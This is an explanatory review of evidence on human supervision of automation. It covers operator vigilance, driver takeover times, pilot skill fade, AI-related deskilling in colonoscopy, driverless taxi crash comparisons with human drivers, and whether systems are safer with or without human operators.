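Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The chemical industry's default credit for an operator assumes at least 15 minutes to respond, which is the bottom of that range.

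Good automation can hide a fault while it grows. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipes slowly clog. The controller opens the cooling valve a little further every hour, so the temperature on the screen stays flat. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb, and the operator has minutes to deal with a problem that began the day before. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for such unusual movements and to fail obviously.

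The last irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Suppose a reactor's AI controller makes one dangerous error every two years, and five crews share the shifts. Each crew then faces an error about once in ten years. If the developer makes the controller ten times more reliable, each crew will face one about once a century, and most operators will retire without ever dealing with one.

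### Attention during a long watch

Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for Britain's air force in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each half hour after that.

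Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end, so Bainbridge's wording is too strong for Mackworth's results. But his pointer jumped every few minutes on average, whereas a plant controller might go wrong once a year. An operator waiting for that could well do worse.

A consistently reliable machine seems to make people less watchful. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers in a flight simulation steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that was supposed to correct engine faults. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the system missed few failures, which suggests that complacency depends partly on what else a person has to do. Giving a control-room operator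 other work to pass a quiet night may therefore make them miss more failures. A traditional remedy is to make operators write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Drivers relax in a similar way. In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, lent 20 people cars with driver assistance for a month. By the end, those whose cars kept themselves in the lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

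Keeping a driver's eyes on the road does not always prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, then put an obstacle in its path that the car would not avoid. Twenty-one of them, or 28%, hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some drivers seem to have expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected this problem.

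### Better routine work, worse failures

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that varied how much of a task a machine performed. As the machine did more, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do. By that reasoning, doctors should cope less well with errors from a CT tool that recommends treatment than with errors from one that only highlights part of the scan.

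The trade-off may not occur everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it among licensed nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulators and did not find it. They argued that results from simplified laboratory tasks might not carry over to complex workplaces. Professional operators also work in teams, with procedures and alarms that a student in a laboratory lacks. More automation does not necessarily make a trained crew worse at handling failures, but the laboratory results are a good reason to test the crew.

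### Takeover times in driving

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment a car asks the driver to take control until the driver first steers, brakes or switches the automation off. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road, when the warning was only visual, and when they had not experienced a takeover earlier in the experiment. They were faster in urgent situations.

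Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph (about 31 metres per second) in non-emergency conditions. The table converts their results and two others into distance travelled at that speed.

| What researchers measured | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover, Zhang and colleagues | 2.7 seconds | 85 metres |
| Typical unhurried takeover, Eriksson and Stanton | About 4.5 seconds | 140 metres |
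| The same, while reading | About 6 seconds | 190 metres |
| Slowest takeover, Eriksson and Stanton | 25.7 seconds | 800 metres |
| Return to steady steering, Merat and colleagues (2014) | 35 to 40 seconds | 1.1 to 1.3 kilometres |

A driver can take back control from automation quickly and still drive badly. Merat and colleagues found in a simulator that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed back control. When Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven, the drivers reacted sooner but made worse decisions.

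The UN rule for Level 3 motorway systems normally gives the driver at least ten seconds' warning, which is enough for a typical takeover. The slowest drivers need longer when they are not under time pressure, so the car must also be able to stop by itself. A Level 2 driver is not guaranteed any warning. Most takeover experiments measure how people respond to an alert, so they leave out the time a driver needs to notice a problem without one, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash had to.

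### What airline pilots keep and lose

Autopilots have flown most of the average airline flight for decades, so airline pilots are a useful group for studying skill fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Those whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying had more of these problems.

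Other studies also found some loss of manual precision. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots who had done more hand-flying recently handled a simulator better on several measures. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Both studies compared different pilots, so differences other than practice may explain part of the results.

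These findings are compatible, because a pilot may fly less accurately after months of little practice but still well enough to land. The results suggest that a simulator check of how smoothly pilots handle the controls could miss their larger weakness in diagnosis and planning. A broad meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998) also found that people lost cognitive skills more readily than physical ones. Bainbridge had expected both to fade.

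### Air France Flight 447

Commentators often attribute the loss of Air France Flight 447, one of Elish's cases of misplaced blame, to pilots forgetting how to fly. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice in the airspeed probes made the speed readings unreliable for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

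The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, while a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. They needed to push the nose down and hold it there to recover, but the aircraft fell with its nose up and hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

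The stall warning's design made the diagnosis harder. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the sensor data as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid and the warning started again.

The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the accident began with the blocked probes, after which the pilots made inappropriate control inputs, did not apply the procedure for unreliable speed, and did not identify the stall. The contributing factors it listed included the absence of any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or in using that procedure there. It also criticised how the cockpit presented the problem and described how cooperation between the pilots broke down.

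The crew had never trained to hand-fly at high altitude, and the BEA did not find that they had once mastered the skill and then lost it through lack of practice. The case is therefore weak evidence for skill fade. It still supports part of Bainbridge's argument, because the autopilot normally flies the cruise and pilots have little chance to learn how the aircraft handles there. A rule that only made pilots hand-fly more take-offs and landings would not have taught the crew this skill.

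### The Polish endoscopy study

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who regularly used AI found fewer adenomas when it was switched off.

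In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

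| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

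The four centres also performed more examinations in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether anyone was rushing.

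The detection rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The men's drop could be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if some of those starting rates had been high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about 0.06 per examination. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

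Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when a detection tool was on. A doctor used to waiting for the tool's marker might continue to search less thoroughly when the tool is off. That would be a lapse of attention, which could recover much faster than a lost skill.

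In one of several letters about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation". In their view, a doctor who leaves AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

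If the hypothesis is right, a trial could exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with unassisted work by doctors who already use AI on other days. During the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, but both rates were below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved before.

### Studies that found no lasting decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. A larger trial published in June 2026 did not confirm that study's finding. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found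 at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require waiting for laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order, so learning over two years could have hidden a decline.

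Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any decline might therefore wear off once doctors stop using the tool. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI more than one that uses it every day and needs its doctors to cope when it fails.

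A Japanese study also gives some reassurance. It followed 53 doctors for three years in a hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve when working without AI, while those who found few did not change significantly. The study was not randomized, and the patients examined with AI differed in important ways from those examined without it. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and 0.7% of those with it, a gap that *Reply to Henry and East* attributes mostly to unmeasured differences between the groups. Those differences could also have affected the comparison of skills.

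### Learning with AI

People who start out supervising automated systems may never learn the skills that earlier operators risk losing. Bainbridge noted that many people supervising automated plants in 1983 had run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this background. Randomized experiments have tested how people learn when AI does part of the work, though mostly outside safety-critical work.

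Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, a version designed to give hints, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the no-AI group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. The hint-giving version largely removed the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write code.

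Both experiments measured learning over a short time, and neither shows that an experienced professional forgets anything. They are more relevant to a trainee radiologist who sees the tool's marks from the first day than to a consultant who read scans for 20 years without them.

AI can also help trainees learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. With so few doctors, one or two talented ones could account for the difference. Trainees may learn what to look for when a tool points out a growth they have overlooked, but perhaps not when it answers before they have looked. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that trainees would learn to look for the AI's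 markings instead of for polyps.

### Deskilling in industry

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has found that companies worry about deskilling, but it has not yet measured it. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) draws on 247 examples of AI use from HSE staff and an anonymous survey distributed mainly through LinkedIn. Respondents feared that workers would become less vigilant, trust AI too much and gradually lose safety-critical expertise. Some also expected that too many alerts would lead people to ignore important ones. The respondents chose to take part and described their own workplaces, so the survey shows which risks they had in mind, not how common those risks are.

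The most frequent use was writing safety documents, such as risk assessments, at about a quarter of the examples. Controlling plant and equipment made up about a fifth. Chambers and colleagues were particularly concerned about deskilling in document writing, because people who let AI write their risk assessments may lose the ability to assess risk. This could weaken a company's safeguards even if its operators still run the equipment themselves.

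Siddique (2026) suggests in *The Competence Shadow* that an engineer who starts from an AI's list of hazards tends to check its items instead of looking for what is missing, and may doubt a hazard that the AI left out. Siddique estimates that checking takes up 60% to 70% of the engineer's effort, but this figure is an assumption in a theoretical model, not a measurement. A company could test it by having some engineers write their own list first.

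The regulator HSE plans to research how relying on AI affects human performance. The project, ThinkSHARP, will concentrate on cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to a tool, as people do with a calculator. Wharton Executive Education (2026) contrasts this with "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's decision as one's own without noticing. In their experiments, access to AI made people more confident even when the AI was wrong about half the time. An operator who offloads a calculation can still judge whether the answer makes sense, so ThinkSHARP will be more useful if it distinguishes offloading from surrender.

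### Skills that no longer matter

Some skills can fade without making anyone less safe. In the Science Media Centre's reactions to the Polish study, one commentator described the argument that doctors' unaided ability doesn't matter if they find more cancer with AI. That argument is sound if the tool is always available and doctors using it do better than they did before it was introduced. The Polish figures don't establish that improvement, since doctors using AI found adenomas slightly less often than they had before its introduction, though the difference could be chance.

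A skill still matters if somebody will need it when the machine fails. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it obsolete. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt the satellites. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that can be stopped simply and cheaply, and the operator of such a plant has less need for the skill to run it by hand.

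Practice can preserve skills that people seldom use. Kluge and Frank (2014) taught volunteers to start up a simulated wastewater plant and tested them again after a break. Those who had a refresher during the break kept more of the skill than those who did not. But rehearsing a familiar emergency may not prepare people for a surprise. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found that airline pilots responded promptly and in similar ways to emergencies presented as they were in training, but their responses were slower and varied far more when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

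## Are systems safer with a human operator than without one?

Some automated systems have a better safety record than human operators, while others still need people to step in when they fail. Driverless taxis have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but airline crews have landed aircraft after failures that no designer had planned for. Few comparisons test the same machine with and without a human supervisor. Most compare a machine with a person working alone, or compare people working with and without a machine's help.

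### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes the most data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas. The researchers work for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), so the study is independent of Waymo apart from its use of the company's mileage figures.

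Teoh and colleagues first had to make the crash reports comparable, because federal rules required driverless car companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read 736 reports from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in only 22% of them. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes with no driver aboard, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

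These judgements were subjective, although Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases against Waymo. They excluded motorways for both groups but could not match the roads in other ways. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which helps explain why injury crashes were 81% lower.

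The study covers too few miles to show whether driverless cars prevent deaths. Human drivers in these areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so at that rate Waymo would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in its 50 million miles. It had none, but that would happen about a third of the time even if its cars were no safer than human drivers.

Waymo's own analysis of September 2026 covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports injury rates of 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404.

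The human rate is an estimate. Waymo raises it to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. In its figures to the end of 2025, Waymo put the human rate there at 7.47 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 using unadjusted police reports from a wider area. Waymo's cars had a lower injury crash rate than either benchmark, so the reduction itself is more certain than its size.

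Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, wrote two studies of insurance claims, so neither study is independent. Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims in the first study's 3.8 million driverless miles. For the second, Waymo (2024) reported nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, which were 88% and 92% fewer, respectively, than Swiss Re would expect from human drivers. But two injury claims, both still open at the time, are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury claims is about 71% to 99%.

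| Study | Driverless miles | Comparator | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 68% fewer crashes | Subjective sorting of reports, slower roads |
| Waymo | Over 270 million | Adjusted police reports | 82% fewer injury crashes | The company chose the adjustments |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability claims against human drivers | 92% fewer injury claims | Company authors, only two claims |

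Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and less well equipped, so the comparison may mostly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. The second Swiss Re study partly answers this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study also compared Waymo with human drivers in the latest generation of cars and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

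These results may not apply to other companies. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company, but it compares the types of crashes, which cannot show how often their cars crash.

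Teoh and colleagues also counted 25 police-reportable crashes in which a person was supervising a Waymo car, but they had no mileage for those cars, so they couldn't compare crash rates with and without a safety driver.

### What remote staff contribute

Waymo's cars get help from remote staff, so their record doesn't show how they would perform with no human involvement. When a car cannot resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, it can send a request for help to a person who sees its camera images. The person suggests what to do, and the car continues to drive itself. Other companies have relied on similar help. In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

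Companies don't publish how many crashes their remote staff prevent. A person who has to read a question and study the camera images can't do much about a pedestrian who steps out a second before impact. Remote staff probably contribute more by getting stuck cars moving again. Remote staff can also make mistakes, as in January 2024, when a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker gave it the wrong instruction.

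Many cars may also need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm. So many requests arrived together that staff took longer to answer, and stopped cars blocked streets. An average crash rate from ordinary days would not have predicted this.

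### Partial automation

Studies so far have found no clear safety benefit from partial automation, in which a car steers and controls its speed under a driver's supervision. IIHS (2024) summarises two studies of older BMW and Nissan models. One, by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, used insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without. Adding Nissan's partial automation system brought no further reduction. BMW's system showed no significant additional benefit either.

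Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined police-reported crashes in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, those with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often, and those with partial automation 62% less often. However, the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. It was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

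Neither study could show whether the system was on when a car crashed, and newer systems may perform better. However, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites Noah Goodall's estimate that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off.

Features that help the driver only in an emergency have a better record. In a study of Mazda cars reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, a basic package of collision warning and emergency braking cut property damage claims by 13%, and the fullest package cut them by 39%. Part of that gain may reflect newer versions of the technology. The fullest package also included adaptive cruise control, so the study doesn't fully separate the effects of emergency features from those of features that drive continuously.

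Partial automation needs a driver to supervise it because it cannot handle many routine situations and would soon crash on its own. The studies suggest only that a driver with partial automation is not clearly safer than a driver with emergency braking.

### Driverless metros

By 2018, 42 cities had fully automated metro lines, totalling more than 1,000 kilometres of track. Serious accidents on these lines seem rare, but researchers do not appear to have published a controlled comparison of injury rates on driverless and staffed lines.

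Comparing the safety of train lines with and without drivers would be difficult because many driverless lines are newer and have platform doors. Paris fitted platform doors to Line 1 as part of its conversion to driverless trains, completed in 2012. If fewer people were hurt afterwards, the cause could be the doors rather than the absence of drivers. Nuremberg would be a better place to study this because it runs driverless trains past platforms without doors and uses sensors to detect people on the track.

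Without reliable accident rates, individual accidents at least show how each arrangement can fail. In 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was moving the wrong way.

A human operator cannot always prevent an accident when automation fails. In Washington in 2009, track equipment failed to detect a stationary train, and automatic controls drove another train towards it. The moving train's operator applied the emergency brake too late to prevent a collision, and nine people died. Human drivers also cause accidents. In Valencia in 2006, a driver took a curve at about twice the speed limit, and 43 people died. On a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, more than 200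 people were hurt when a member of staff manually drove an empty train in the wrong direction and it hit a passenger train.

### Breast screening and tests that AI reads alone

Medicine has randomized trials of AI, though most have a doctor in every group. The largest in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read each mammogram, and a second also read those with the highest scores. Both could see the software's score and marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

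Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, radiologists made 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about as common, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women, so detecting more does not prove that their health improved. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse.

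MASAI supports replacing one of two radiologists with AI for most images. It does not test removing both, and its results come from one country, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists.

Another Swedish study came closer to testing AI alone. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system separately read mammograms from 55,581 women, then calculated how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

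| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

A radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, or about one more for every 3,700 women. But radiologists discussed every flagged image before deciding whether to call the woman back, so even the AI alone was not working entirely without them. The study also could not count cancers that every reader missed.

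AI already makes some screening decisions alone. Scotland's diabetic eye-screening programme has used software since the early 2010s to clear photographs that show no disease, without a human grading them. In an American trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an immediate eye test that AI read alone or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. The trial showed that AI made it easier to get tested, but it did not show that AI read the images better than a specialist. A co-author of the study founded the company that makes the software.

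### Automatic rescue in fighter aircraft

In some aircraft, the pilot flies and an automatic system takes over if the pilot fails. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

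The F-16 needed an automatic system to avoid ground collisions because about three-quarters of its pilot deaths had come from flying a working aircraft into the ground. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his aircraft dived. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness.

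The system's developers have credited it with saving more than ten pilots. This is a count of individual rescues, not a comparison of crash rates before and after the system was introduced. Some of the pilots might have recovered in time by themselves, though this is implausible for those who were unconscious.

The system activates only at almost the last moment, after a competent pilot would normally have acted. This keeps false activations rare and gives pilots less reason to turn it off. Automatic emergency braking works in a similar way. Both also have a narrow task that engineers can define in advance, much like a reactor trip.

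False data can make automatic protection dangerous, as it did with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2008, false data caused the flight computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, to pitch the nose down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. The pilots regained control and landed.

### Flights saved by their crews

Some of the best evidence for keeping human operators comes from failures designers had not planned for. In 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no normal way to steer. With help from an instructor travelling as a passenger, they learned to turn the aircraft by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing in Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

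In 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after it left New York. The airline's checklist for losing both engines was written for an aircraft at high altitude, so the crew had too little time to finish it. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The Airbus's computers also helped by keeping the aircraft from stalling as it descended.

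In 2010 an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, exploded and sent debris through the wing and its wiring. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through a long series of warnings and deciding which systems they could still trust. They then landed in Singapore, and none of the 469 people aboard were injured.

These flights are famous because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how often crews prevent accidents. Airlines study ordinary flights through line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit and record problems and how pilots handle them. In a 2013 report, an American government and industry group estimated from these audits that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights.

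Holbrook and colleagues (2019) of NASA applied that share to about 244 million airline flights between 2007 and 2016 and estimated that roughly 49 million had a malfunction. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error contributed to 80% of them, or about 310, pilots successfully managed roughly 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

That ratio does not measure lives saved. Many malfunctions are minor, such as a faulty indicator with a working backup, and would not have caused an accident even if the pilots had ignored them. Software could probably handle some of the others. Still, accident records leave out most of what pilots do.

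### Why rescues are undercounted

Accident statistics include crashes caused by crew error, but they may leave out crashes that crews prevent, because there may be nothing to investigate when a crew notices a fault, fixes it and lands. This can make removing the crew look safer than it is.

Suppose an airline fleet has 1,000 dangerous equipment failures a year. The crews recover from 990 of them and crash after the other 10. They also cause 20 accidents through their own mistakes. If investigators find some crew error in all 30 accidents, every accident will count as human error in the statistics. Removing the crews would prevent the 20 accidents they caused, but an automatic replacement would have to handle at least 970 of the 1,000 failures to match the crews' total of 30 accidents.

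Accident reports also undercount automation's successes. If a car's computer brakes for a child the driver didn't see, there may be no crash to report. A fair comparison therefore needs records of ordinary operation, including machine errors that people corrected and human errors that machines corrected.

### The dispute over average risk

Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car can be safer than a human driver on average and still not be acceptably safe. In one of their hypothetical examples, total deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign.

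The school bus example involves a transfer of risk. Suppose human driving kills 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and a new system would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrians would be 50% more likely to be killed and might get none of the benefit. Koopman and Widen found that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents the San Francisco fire department reported were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

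A driver who runs a stop sign and kills a pedestrian can't escape liability for negligence by pointing to years of careful driving. Koopman and Widen want automated cars to meet the same standard of care. American vehicle regulators also tend to look for specific defects, and have not usually weighed them against a vehicle's overall safety record.

Koopman and Widen also object to what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a company adds automatic braking that makes its cars 30% safer, then adds a driving feature that cancels a third of this gain. The cars are still safer than average, but the driving feature has made them more dangerous than they would be with automatic braking alone.

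The reply is that waiting for a better system also leads to deaths. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation popularised the idea that companies should deploy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than human drivers. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, also complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

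The number of lives lost by delaying driverless cars depends on how much safer they are than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars covered a tenth of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 400 lives a year. If they were 80% safer, they would save about 3,200. An error in the benchmark could account for all of the smaller gain, but is much less likely to account for the larger one.

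Waymo's results make the argument about delay stronger than it was in 2018, when Uber was testing a car that could not reliably predict a pedestrian's path. They also show little sign that harm has shifted to people outside the car. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues estimated a crash rate for cyclists slightly worse than the human rate, but they had only three crashes to work from.

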